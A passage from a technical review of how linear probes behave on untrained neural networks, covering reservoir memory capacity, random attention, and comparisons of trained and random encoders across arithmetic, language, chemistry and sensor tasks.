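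A lookup table for all 20 bits would need 1,048,576 one-hot features, the same number the counting bound requires to predict every parity perfectly. It would also fail on inputs outside the training set, because each input has its own weight and training would adjust only the weights of inputs in that set.

Untrained token embeddings work much like a one-hot code as long as there are no more tokens than dimensions. For a small vocabulary, such as digits, a linear probe on these embeddings can therefore compute any function of one token. A target that depends on two tokens may still require an interaction between them, such as XOR.

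### Arithmetic with digits

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows both cases in one network. It trains transformers on one step of the Collatz map *T*, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The networks read the digits of *n* in sequence and write the digits of *T*(*n*).

She averaged the final states of a base-8 network's encoder, the part that reads the input, over digit positions and fitted linear classifiers to the averages. She compared the trained encoder with an untrained one of the same architecture and with a one-hot code of the digits. The table gives held-out accuracy. The network's predictions on new numbers became reliable only at about step 44,000.

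| Representation | *n* mod 16 | Carry from the last digit | Leading digit of *T*(*n*) | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.904 |
| Trained, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| Trained, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

The first two targets are lookups. In base 8, the last digit is *n* mod 8, and it alone determines the carry into the next digit when computing 3*n* + 1. The remainder *n* mod 16 also depends on whether the second-last digit is odd. A linear classifier can still find it by giving each of the 16 classes one point if the last digit matches and one point if the second-last digit has the right parity, since only the correct class gets both points.

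The leading digit of *T*(*n*) is different because the last digit of *n* determines which rule applies. In base 8, 100 is written 144 and 101 is written 145. Halving 100 gives 50, which is 62 in base 8, while 3 × 101 + 1 = 304, which is 460. Changing the last digit of the input therefore changes the leading digit of the result from 6 to 4. A linear classifier on the one-hot digits cannot represent this kind of interaction in general, and it got 60.7% right.

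The untrained encoder raised accuracy on this target by 24.5 points, as we would expect if random nonlinear features made some interactions readable. Training added another 14.3 points. If we compared the trained network only with the raw digits, we would attribute the whole 38.8-point gain to training. The trained network's perfect scores on the lookup targets are no evidence of learning.

The features that training added also reduced the number of examples that a new decoder needed. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze each encoder and trained a new decoder, the part that outputs the answer, on it. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the untrained one. With 50,000, accuracy was about 99% or higher on both, and slightly higher on the untrained encoder. The untrained encoder evidently kept the necessary information, but in a form that the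 decoder needed many more examples to use. She tried only one learning rate, so other settings might narrow the gap at 1,000 numbers.

A second experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and probed its activations at the last digit of the input. When the model's weights were random, probes recovered the last digit and the remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 perfectly. Their accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.94 for *n* mod 16 and *T*(*n*) mod 8, which also depend on the second-last digit. Information about the second-last digit can reach the probed position only through attention. During pretraining, probes recovered both of these targets perfectly from step 1,000 onwards.

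### Following a permutation

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes failed completely on an untrained network. The task gives a transformer a shuffled list of arrows that connect 16 nodes into a single cycle. The network must start at a given node, follow a given number of arrows (hops) and name the node it reaches.

Sesodia and colleagues fitted probes at the position just before the answer to predict the node reached after each hop. Their main network was a looped transformer, which runs the same block of four layers eight times. After successful training, the nodes became decodable one after another as the loop progressed. In one run with four hops, this happened at layers 8, 12, 16 and 16, counting a node as decodable once the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. On an untrained looped network, accuracy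 was within 0.008 of chance, 1/16, for every hop at every layer tested. They conclude that the probe signal comes from the trained weights.

Random features should do poorly on this task. With a one-hot code, even the first hop requires a sum of products of three inputs, which record the start node, the source of an arrow in the list, and that arrow's destination. Each further hop adds two factors to every product.

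But the untrained network was probably not a test of random features. Sesodia and colleagues initialize the output weights of every attention and feed-forward step in their looped networks to zero. Until training changes those weights, the blocks add nothing to the activations, and no information moves between positions. The probe reads the activations at a space character, so its input would be the same vector for every prompt, and it could only guess. The deviations of up to 0.008 are about what chance would produce across dozens of probes with 5,000 held-out queries each.

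A better comparison would be an untrained network with ordinary random weights, in which attention does mix the positions. Sesodia and colleagues probed 32-layer networks that started from ordinary random weights and did not reuse layers, but only after training. At the learning rate they used for the looped network, none of the five runs learned the task, and at most the first hop became decodable. At a lower learning rate, four of five runs learned it, and in the three they probed, all hops became decodable, mostly in the last eight layers. These results link the decodability of later hops to learning the task, which the untrained looped network could not do.

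## Memory in untrained recurrent networks and transformers

Probes found nothing on the untrained looped transformer because its zero output weights kept information from moving between positions. In most untrained language models, however, the activations at one word also depend on earlier words, so a probe can predict some properties of the earlier text. How much of the earlier input a linear readout can recover is a central question in reservoir computing, a field that trains readouts on random recurrent networks.

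### Random recurrent networks with trained readouts

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of activations, its state, which it updates at every step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wh*ₜ₋₁ + *vu*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *v* and *W* are the input and recurrent weights, and *f* is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a reservoir, *W* and *v* are random and fixed, and only a linear readout from the state is trained. A linear probe on an untrained recurrent network is therefore a reservoir readout.

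In *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger (2001) proposed training only the output weights of a random recurrent network as a fast alternative to training the whole network. Maass, Natschläger and Markram independently developed the same idea for networks of spiking neurons. Jaeger compared the random network to a reservoir of varied signals, which the output weights combine.

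One of Jaeger's examples used a network of 100 units. Each recurrent weight was zero with a probability of 95%, and otherwise +0.4 or −0.4. The input was the wave sin(*t*/5), and the target was ½ sin⁷(*t*/5). Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, and fitted the output weights to the rest by linear regression. The mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each unit distorted the wave in its own way, and a weighted sum of the distorted waves gave the target. The target depends only on the current input, so the example demonstrates nonlinear processing but not memory.

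### The echo state property

A readout is useful only if the network's state depends on its inputs and not on its initial state. Jaeger's condition for this, the echo state property, holds when the full input history uniquely determines the current state.

Suppose two copies of a tanh network start in different states and receive the same inputs. Applying tanh never moves two numbers further apart, so each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most the largest singular value of *W*, which is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a vector. If this value is 0.9, the distance after 100 steps is at most 0.00003 times the initial distance. A largest singular value below 1 therefore guarantees the echo state property.

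The property fails if the spectral radius of *W*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is above 1 and the inputs can all be zero. With zero inputs, a copy of the network that starts at exactly zero stays there, while a copy that starts nearby can move away.

The spectral radius is never larger than the largest singular value but can be smaller, so the two conditions don't cover every network. For a large *M* × *M* matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation *g*/√*M*, the spectral radius is about *g* and the largest singular value about 2*g*, so neither condition determines whether the network has the property when *g* is between ½ and 1. In Jaeger's experiments, every standard sigmoid network with a spectral radius below 1 had the property.

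Strong inputs can produce the echo state property even when the spectral radius is above 1. Jaeger's example is a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2. Without input, it settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it starts. If all inputs lie between 3 and 4, the unit stays on the flatter part of tanh, where each step shrinks the difference between two states by at least 16%, so the effect of the starting point fades.

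*The Reservoir Attention Network* (Leonhart, 2026) studies random reservoirs attached to pretrained language models. Without input, copies of a reservoir started in different states converged when the spectral radius was 0.9 or less and stayed apart when it was above 1. With inputs of ordinary size, they converged at every spectral radius tested, up to 2.

### Memory capacity

Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For each delay *k*, we fit a linear readout to predict the past input *u*ₜ₋ₖ from the current state *h*ₜ. The memory capacity is the sum of the readouts' R² values over all delays, starting from *k* = 0.

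Jaeger introduced this measure in a follow-up report and proved that it cannot exceed the number of units *M*. The bound follows from the counting argument in the previous section, because independent past inputs are uncorrelated targets and a probe on the state has only *M* features. The bound holds for any function *f*.

For a linear network, where *f*(*z*) = *z*, we can calculate the sum exactly. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, do this in three steps:

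1. An input that arrived *k* steps ago has since passed through *W* *k* times, so it contributes *p*ₖ*u*ₜ₋ₖ to the state, where *p*ₖ = *W*ᵏ*v*. The state is the sum of these contributions, and its covariance matrix is *C* = Σ *p*ₖ*p*ₖᵀ.
2. The best readout weights for delay *k* are *C*⁻¹*p*ₖ, and their R² is *p*ₖᵀ*C*⁻¹*p*ₖ.
3. This number equals the trace of *C*⁻¹*p*ₖ*p*ₖᵀ. Summing over *k* gives the trace of *C*⁻¹*C*, which is the *M* × *M* identity matrix, so the total is *M*.

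The calculation requires *C* to be invertible, which means that the vectors *p*ₖ must span all *M* dimensions.

The inputs also have to be independent. If every input repeated the one before it, a single unit could recover the whole past, and the sum would be infinite. Ordinary text lies between these extremes because neighbouring words are related, so a probe may predict an earlier word partly from the current one, without any memory in the network.

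### A delay line and a leaky unit

In a delay line of *M* units, the first unit takes the current input and every other unit copies the previous value of the unit before it. The state is a list of the last *M* inputs. A readout can recover each of them perfectly but nothing older, so the capacity is *M*.

A single leaky unit spreads its memory out instead. Its update is

*h*ₜ = *a* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ,

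with *a* between 0 and 1, so *h*ₜ is the sum of all past inputs, each weighted by *a*ᵏ. The variance of *h*ₜ is 1 + *a*² + *a*⁴ + … = 1/(1 − *a*²), and its covariance with *u*ₜ₋ₖ is *a*ᵏ. The R² for delay *k* is the squared covariance divided by the variance, which is (1 − *a*²)*a*²ᵏ. These shares add up to 1 for every value of *a*.

| Delay *k* | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
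| 0 | 75% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 12% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

With *a* = 0.9, the ten most recent inputs account for 88% of the total. Raising *a* to 0.99 extends the memory much further back, but no single input is then recovered with an R² above 2%.

A probe can recover more of the current input from several leaky units than from any one of them, because subtracting one unit from another cancels part of the older inputs. For example, two units with *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.5, driven by the same input, have a total capacity of 2, and a probe on both recovers 80% of the variance of the current input.

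### Why measured capacity differs from the theory

The condition that the vectors *p*ₖ span all *M* dimensions is Kalman's controllability condition from control theory. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* cites a 2020 proof by Gonon and colleagues that the capacity of a linear network equals the rank of its controllability matrix, and notes that many published measurements contradict this result. Random weights almost always give full rank, so a random linear network should have capacity *M*.

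Limited numerical precision is a likely cause of such contradictions. For example, a linear network of 100 units has a capacity of 100 in theory if it halves its state at every step and rotates it so that the last 100 inputs lie along perpendicular directions. But after 60 steps an input has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹⁸, and each unit's activation adds it to much larger recent inputs. Double-precision numbers keep about 16 digits, so rounding erases the old input. A simulation would recover only about the last 50 inputs.

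Estimates can also be too high if researchers compute R² on the data they used for fitting. In that case, *M* units explain on average a share *M*/*T* of the variance of an unrelated target over *T* time steps. With 50 units and 10,000 steps, this is 0.005 per delay, so summing over 1,000 delays would add about 5 to a capacity that cannot exceed 50.

### Noise and saturation

White and colleagues also added random noise of variance ε to every unit at every step. For a leaky unit, this divides every share by 1 + ε. In a delay line whose copies do not shrink the signal, each copy adds new noise, so the R² for delay *k* falls to 1/(1 + (*k* + 1)ε). With ε = 0.01, R² is one half at delay 99. A line of 400 units then has a capacity of about 160, and extending it to 1,000 units adds only about 80 more.

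A random orthogonal matrix rotates the state without stretching it, and White and colleagues combined such a matrix with a small amount of shrinkage at each step. Shrinkage reduces interference from very old inputs but also weakens the signal, so the best amount balances the two effects. For a large network with a fixed, small noise level ε, their formula gives an R² above one half for about 1/(*e*ε) steps. That is about 37 steps when ε = 0.01, however many units the network has. Memory grows in proportion to the number of units *M* only if the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*M*.

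In simulations by White and colleagues, the memory capacity of recurrent networks with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, a common initialisation, did not appear to grow in proportion to network size. In theory, a noiseless network with small recurrent weights recovers its last *M* inputs, but only with exponentially large readout weights.

An untrained network on a computer has no noise apart from rounding, but a probe usually has a ridge penalty, which on average has the same effect as adding independent noise to each unit's activations before fitting. The noisy results are therefore a better guide than the bound of *M* to how many past inputs a probe can recover, and they suggest that ordinary probes on ordinary random networks will recover far fewer than *M*.

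Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, used a related measure that divides the signal-to-noise ratio of each past input in the current state by its ratio when it arrived. Summed over delays, this measure is 1 for any linear network whose matrix *W* is normal (*WW*ᵀ = *W*ᵀ*W*), which includes symmetric and orthogonal matrices, and at most *M* for other linear networks. For a noisy delay line, the sum is 1 + ½ + … + 1/*M*, or about 6.6 for 400 units. Reaching *M* requires a network that amplifies its input over roughly *M* steps, which a random draw of weights is unlikely to produce.

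Amplification drives bounded units towards saturation. Ganguli and colleagues found that memory in a network of *M* saturating units cannot exceed √*M*, or about 28 for 768 units. Reaching this limit takes a special design that spreads the signal over more and more units as it passes through the network.

Saturation is also a practical problem. When Leonhart fed a reservoir with activations from the middle of GPT-2, about 86% of its units were close to −1 or 1, compared with less than 15% for synthetic noise. Scaling the inputs down to between a tenth and a quarter of their size largely fixed this.

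In a separate memory test with independent random inputs, Leonhart fitted a ridge readout to a random tanh reservoir. The readout recovered inputs almost perfectly up to about 12 steps back, and with an R² above 0.5 up to about 18 steps back. The reservoir's linear memory capacity, summed from delay 1, was 17.4, and capacities across 12 random reservoirs ranged from 17.4 to 20.7. Other reservoirs in the study had 300 units or more. If the tested reservoir was as large, its capacity was less than 6% of the maximum.

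### Memory and nonlinear processing

The rest of the maximum may come from nonlinear functions of the past inputs that a probe can read. We can extend memory capacity to include these functions by taking a complete set of uncorrelated functions of the input history, such as *u*ₜ₋₂ or the product *u*ₜ₋₂*u*ₜ₋₃, and adding the R² of the best readout for each.

This total processing capacity is exactly *M* for every noiseless network that has the echo state property and in which no unit is a weighted sum of the others. In the counting argument, each of *M* uncorrelated weighted sums of the units adds at most 1 to the total. In these networks each sum adds exactly 1, because it is a function of the input history, so the complete set explains all of its variance.

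A network can thus recover more past inputs only by computing fewer nonlinear functions of them. For example, suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any function of the last two inputs is a weighted sum of a constant and three uncorrelated functions, *u*ₜ, *u*ₜ₋₁ and their product. A linear probe cannot recover the product, which is the XOR target, from a two-unit network that stores both inputs, and it cannot recover *u*ₜ₋₁ from one that stores *u*ₜ and the product.

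Noise and additional input signals use up part of the total memory capacity. In the leaky unit with noise, 1/(1 + ε) of the capacity goes to the inputs and ε/(1 + ε) to past noise. If a linear network receives several independent signals of equal strength through random weights, each gets an equal share of the capacity on average.

The size of the input affects how a tanh network divides its capacity between linear and nonlinear functions. A small input keeps the units in the range where tanh is nearly linear. For a single unit without recurrence, tanh(*gu*), with *u* spread evenly between −1 and 1, the linear function *u* accounts for 99.5% of the variance when *g* = 1 but only 75% when *g* is very large. Cubic and higher terms account for the rest.

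A network's symmetry also affects which nonlinear functions it computes. Because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), reversing the sign of every past input to a tanh network without offsets reverses the sign of every activation, but the product of two inputs keeps its sign. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, this product is uncorrelated with every readout, so no linear probe can recover XOR from such a network, however large it is. Adding random offsets to the units removes this obstacle.

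### Reading earlier words

A linear probe can therefore recover recent words from an untrained recurrent network. The maximum number of words depends on the size of the network's state and on how many uncorrelated targets each word contributes. If the inputs are random digits, the identity of each digit corresponds to nine uncorrelated targets, so a state of 768 units can hold at most 85 digits in linearly readable form. For a target with 45 classes, such as part of speech, the limit is about 17 words. If the words come from a vocabulary of 10,000 equally common words, a linear probe on 768 units can explain on average less than 8% of the variance in a word's exact identity, even for one position.

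Fading memory is less of a problem when the target depends on the recent past. Leonhart fitted a readout to predict whether a rare trigger event had occurred in the last five steps. On held-out data, the readout from a random reservoir of 300 units scored an F1 of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while a readout from the current input alone scored 0.34. If a probe on a trained network scored as high as the reservoir readout, the result could easily be mistaken for evidence that training had taught the network to keep track of the trigger.

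### How random attention mixes past tokens

A transformer uses attention to combine the vectors at different positions, instead of updating a state from word to word. For each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix and outputs the weighted average of the results.

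In an untrained transformer, the attention weights are usually close to equal. For example, in a model of width 768 with 64-dimensional heads, parameters drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, and inputs normalised to a mean square of 1, each entry of a query or key vector has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55. After the usual division by √64, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The attention weights therefore typically differ by about a third, and the head outputs roughly the plain average of all positions so far.

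If each position held one independent random number, the average of *t* positions would recover each number with an R² of 1/*t*. These R² values add up to 1, as they do for the leaky unit, but they do not fade with distance. After 100 tokens, the head's output contains as much information about the first token as about the ninety-ninth. The residual connection also passes on the current token's vector in full.

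If the vocabulary is small, a probe can read roughly how often each token has occurred from the average of the token vectors. An exact average would contain no information about order, but some gets through because the attention scores are not exactly equal. With position embeddings, each head gives slightly different weights to different positions, much as leaky units with different values of *a* do for different delays. The feed-forward step in the first block also computes random nonlinear functions of each token together with its position, and the attention step in the second block averages the results.

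A probe needs large weights to use such small differences, so recovering one particular earlier token from an untrained transformer should be much harder than recovering counts or the latest token.

### Belief states in trained and untrained transformers

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested how much of a sequence's history probes can recover from small trained and untrained transformers. The sequences came from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each one. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these four probabilities make up the belief state.

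Calculating a belief state takes two steps for each symbol. In the easiest of X's three settings, the four states emit the first symbol with probabilities of 0.78, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees this symbol should give the first state a probability of 0.78/0.94 = 0.83. Applying the transition probabilities then gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03 for the next hidden state. The medium and hard settings use the same transitions, but their states have more similar emission probabilities, so each symbol reveals less about the hidden state.

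X trained transformers with two blocks and a width of 64, using five random seeds for each setting. Training stopped when a network's loss on predicting the next symbol was within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. X then fitted a ridge regression from the activations after the second block to the exact belief states, and tested it on new sequences. The probe's R² was 0.925 in the easy setting, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one.

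X compared this probe with one on an untrained transformer of the same architecture and one on an explicit record of the last four symbols. It measured each probe's error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted belief states, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
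| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Training made the networks nearly optimal at predicting the next symbol, but the belief states were not reliably easier to read from the trained network than from the untrained one. The last four symbols predicted the belief states slightly better than the trained network did in the easy setting and much better in the other two.

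Much of this is due to the process. Without new symbols, the difference between any two belief states eventually shrinks to about 0.65 of its size at each step (the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix), so about a sixth of it remains after four steps. The belief state therefore depends mostly on the last few symbols. The latest symbol is directly available at the probed position, and random attention adds some information about the others. The 64 dimensions are also enough, since a record of four symbols needs only 20.

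X did find an effect of training with its second measure. It grouped the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often sequences moved from one cluster to another. The table gives the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and these estimates, with randomly assigned states for comparison.

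| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.359 |

In the medium setting, the trained network did better than the untrained one for all five seeds. In the easy setting, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and in the hard setting both networks scored about the same as random states. The record of the last four symbols, which had given the best belief predictions, was by far the worst here. One likely reason is that clustering groups points by distance, so it can find the hidden states only if they cause large differences between the activations. A linear probe can amplify small differences. Training may therefore have enlarged differences that the probe could already detect.

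X also replaced activations in the trained networks with the average activation of a chosen cluster. In the easy setting, using the right cluster reduced the KL divergence between the output and the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the wrong cluster increased it to 0.938. In the hard setting, the right and wrong clusters had almost the same effect.

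These networks were small and the data were artificial, and processes with short memory are the easiest for an untrained network. A harder test would be a process whose hidden state flips each time a certain symbol appears. If the starting state is known, the belief state then depends on whether that symbol has appeared an even or odd number of times in the whole history, and random features are very inefficient at representing parities of many inputs.

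## What probes of untrained networks have found

According to random-feature theory, a probe on an untrained network should do well when the target is a simple function of the input, such as a weighted sum, or depends on a single token or the last few tokens. It should do badly when the target combines many inputs, or when the probe must treat different words alike because of their meaning, which a network learns only through training. More labelled examples should narrow the gap between untrained and trained networks. Published experiments allow a rough check of these predictions, although most of the researchers had other aims.

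### Random sentence encoders

A sentence encoder combines a sentence's word vectors into a single vector. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) measured how much better two well-known trained encoders performed than random ones. InferSent is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained on labelled pairs of sentences. SkipThought is a recurrent network trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences.

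Their three random encoders started from pretrained word vectors of 300 numbers and produced sentence vectors of 4,096:

- A random projection multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results over the words, by sum, average or maximum. A ReLU afterwards is optional.
- An untrained LSTM reads the sentence in both directions, and the encoder pools its states.
- An echo state network does the same with a reservoir.

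Wieting and Kiela fitted logistic regression to each encoder's output on ten standard tasks, including predicting the sentiment of film reviews, the type of a question and the relatedness of two sentences. They used five random seeds for each random encoder. The table averages their published scores over the ten tasks. Two of the tasks were scored by correlation, and for these a correlation of 0.75 counts as 75 points.

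| Encoder | Width | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the word vectors | 300 | 79.9 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.4 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 84.5 |

Wieting and Kiela report that the best random encoder on each task trailed InferSent by 1.7 points on average and beat SkipThought by 0.4. Picking the best of three for each task slightly favours the random encoders, but the gaps are nearly the same for the echo state network alone, at 1.8 and 0.3. They note that the comparison with SkipThought is less fair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

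A plain average of the word vectors, with no random layer, scores only 4.7 points below InferSent. Most of the performance therefore comes from the pretrained word vectors, as Wieting and Kiela conclude. The best random encoder scores about 3 points higher than plain averaging, and training the encoder adds about 2 more.

### How much Cover's theorem explains

Wieting and Kiela motivate their encoders with the popular sentence about casting a problem nonlinearly into a high-dimensional space, which they attribute to Cover. Cover's theorem explains little of their result, because it concerns only the examples used for fitting, and all their scores are for held-out sentences.

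It also does not apply to the random projection in the way they suggest. If the encoder pools by sum or average and omits the ReLU, pooling before or after the projection gives the same result, because the projection is linear. For the same reason, the 4,096 numbers span no more dimensions than the input's 300, so the capacity is about 600 sentences instead of 8,000. Any improvement must come from the fitting, for example because the same penalty on the weights has a different effect.

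Max pooling makes the encoder nonlinear. If words were single numbers, the sentences (1, −1) and (0, 0) would have the same average but different maxima. A max-pooled unit responds only to the word furthest in its direction, however long the sentence is.

A follow-up study, *Neural Language Priors* (Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues, 2019), repeated the random projection with maximum pooling throughout. Compared with the plain average of word vectors, it scored 7.0 points higher on question type, 3.4 higher on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and 0.9 higher on a third task, but 0.4 to 2.0 lower on the other five. A question's type often depends on a single word such as "who" or "when", so a feature that detects individual words should help there.

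Wieting and Kiela also widened the random encoders to 24,576 dimensions. The echo state network's score on question type rose from 87.9% to 92.2%, while InferSent's stayed at about 90.7% after a random projection to the same width. Scores mostly rose with width, which they took as support for Cover's theorem. The kernel theory also predicts that scores on held-out examples rise with width, because a wider random layer comes closer to its kernel.

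### Words, order and meaning

Wieting and Kiela ran ten probing tasks to see which properties of a sentence a random encoder preserves. The table shows the accuracy on six of them.

| Target | Plain average | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
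| Sentence length (six bins) | 60.5 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are in reversed order | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

The random encoders did best on targets that depend mainly on which words occur. The random projection identified words better than either trained encoder, and 17 points better than SkipThought. SkipThought may have discarded exact words in favour of meaning.

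Swapping two words leaves the average of the word vectors unchanged, so a probe on that average cannot detect the swap. The random projection has the same problem because it treats each word separately. The echo state network, which also outperformed InferSent, did better than both because a reservoir's state depends on the order of its inputs, as reservoir theory predicts.

Detecting a replaced word requires knowing which words normally go together. No random encoder scored above chance, though the trained encoders did little better.

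### Architectures and settings

Enguehard and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate architecture helps when its weights are random. They tried convolutions over three or four neighbouring words, self-attention, and a TreeLSTM, which combines words in the order given by a separate grammatical parser. Only the TreeLSTM noticeably beat the random projection, and only on question type, by 90.3% to 88.5%. The standard deviations over seeds were 0.7 and 1.3 points, so even this difference is uncertain. Self-attention scored 73.7% on entailment, compared with 82.1% for the random projection.

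Widening the convolution from three words to four lowered the score on all eight tasks. In Daniely and colleagues' theory, a random convolutional layer suits targets that depend on combinations of neighbouring inputs. If a task depends mostly on single words, mixing each word with its neighbours only makes that word harder for a linear probe to detect.

The choice of random weights also mattered. Wieting and Kiela had tuned the settings of their echo state network on validation data for each task. Enguehard and colleagues used one fixed setting, and their network did worse on seven of the eight tasks, including film reviews, where it scored 70.4% compared with 78.1% for the tuned version. The kernel theory predicts this sensitivity. Wieting and Kiela's encoders were untrained, but tuning made their settings partly dependent on the labels.

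### The amount of labelled data

Zhang and Bowman had found a different limit a year earlier, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does* (2018). They trained classifiers on frozen LSTMs to predict each word's part of speech and its CCG supertag, a more detailed grammatical label. Untrained LSTMs did strikingly well, but this effect disappeared when the classifiers had less labelled data.

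This result would make sense if probes memorise the labels of individual words, which is the effect that control tasks measure. With a small training set, a probe has to label new words by their similarity to known ones, and a trained network represents that similarity better. In kernel theory, a probe also needs more examples to learn targets on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. Under both accounts, the gap between trained and untrained networks should close with more data, as it did for Gomezjurado Gonzalez's arithmetic decoders.

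With few training examples, linear probes can be much more accurate on pretrained weights than on random ones. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, fitted linear probes to the last layer of GPT-2, using 300 tweets labelled as positive or negative. On the 59 remaining tweets, accuracy was 86.3% with pretrained weights and 57.8% with random weights. The probe on random weights was 85.7% accurate on the training tweets, so much of what it had fitted did not generalize to new tweets.

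In a GPT-2 with random weights, "great" and "wonderful" have unrelated vectors, so the probe must learn each word's sentiment separately from 300 tweets, in which most words are rare. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders, which used pretrained word vectors, scored between 77% and 83% on two sentiment tasks. The texts and training sets were different, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much the word vectors contribute.

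### Molecular properties

In the study by A S and colleagues, the untrained network matched the trained one on all eleven chemical properties. The trained network builds molecules step by step, and its training reward was drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties. The probes read 256 activations per molecule and were fitted on 80% of the 32,054 molecules, about 50 times as many as a probe of this size could fit with random labels. Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored at chance. Neither Cover's theorem nor memorisation can therefore explain the scores.

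The targets were easy to compute from the input. Each was a fixed function of the molecule's atoms and bonds. Size, for example, was the molecule's weight divided by 500, which is a weighted sum of atom counts. A probe on the trained network predicted it with an R² of 0.996, and a probe on the untrained network did marginally better.

Drug-likeness is a nonlinear function of such quantities, and both networks did much worse on it, with an R² of 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for the untrained one. A linear probe applied directly to standard chemical descriptors reached 0.61. The untrained network's random layers made the nonlinear part of drug-likeness no easier to read than the descriptors did, and training the network for drug-likeness barely helped.

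The largest gain from training was 0.036, for flexibility, measured as the number of bonds that can rotate. The descriptors beat the trained network on this target by about 0.20, although they did not include the bond count itself.

A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation. They tested only the trained network on the harder case of molecules whose core structure did not occur in the training set, and its scores barely changed. They note that training clearly had an effect, since only the trained network can produce molecules with high rewards, but these probes could not detect it.

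### Machine faults

*FactoryBench* (2026) is a set of questions that tests whether language models understand sensor recordings from industrial robots. The researchers also fitted linear probes to the frozen activations of one open-weight model. A probe that predicted whether the recording contained a fault scored 0.83, well above chance, while the model's own answers scored 0.37, below chance. *FactoryBench* presents this as the model failing to read out information that its activations contain.

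In the controls, a probe on an untrained network scored 0.84, and one on simple statistics of the raw signals scored 0.83. The trained model's activations do contain the information, but so do the recordings, and nothing suggests that the model did anything to extract it. A probe score of 0.83 is therefore little evidence that the model recognised the faults but failed to report them.

The success of the raw statistics makes physical sense because several of the faults are collisions or jams that cause a sudden spike in force. Identifying the type of fault was harder, and training again gave no advantage. The probe scored 0.49 on the trained model and 0.52 on the untrained network. *FactoryBench* concludes that the model has no learned representation of fault type.

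Researchers can mistake a random network for a trained one. The first version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) credited good results on vibration signals to an encoder trained on brief disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors. The researchers audited their own work and found that the saved embeddings were overwhelmingly consistent with untrained random features, but they could not prove that the encoder was untrained because the original code that produced the embeddings was missing. Their method detected anomalies with a simple statistic instead of a fitted probe, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with probes.

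### Semantic roles

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, included a comparison with a random network in their score. They trained four transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether a linear readout of the activations could identify who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", the readout had to mark the start and end of the answer. Its F1 score measured the overlap between the predicted and correct words.

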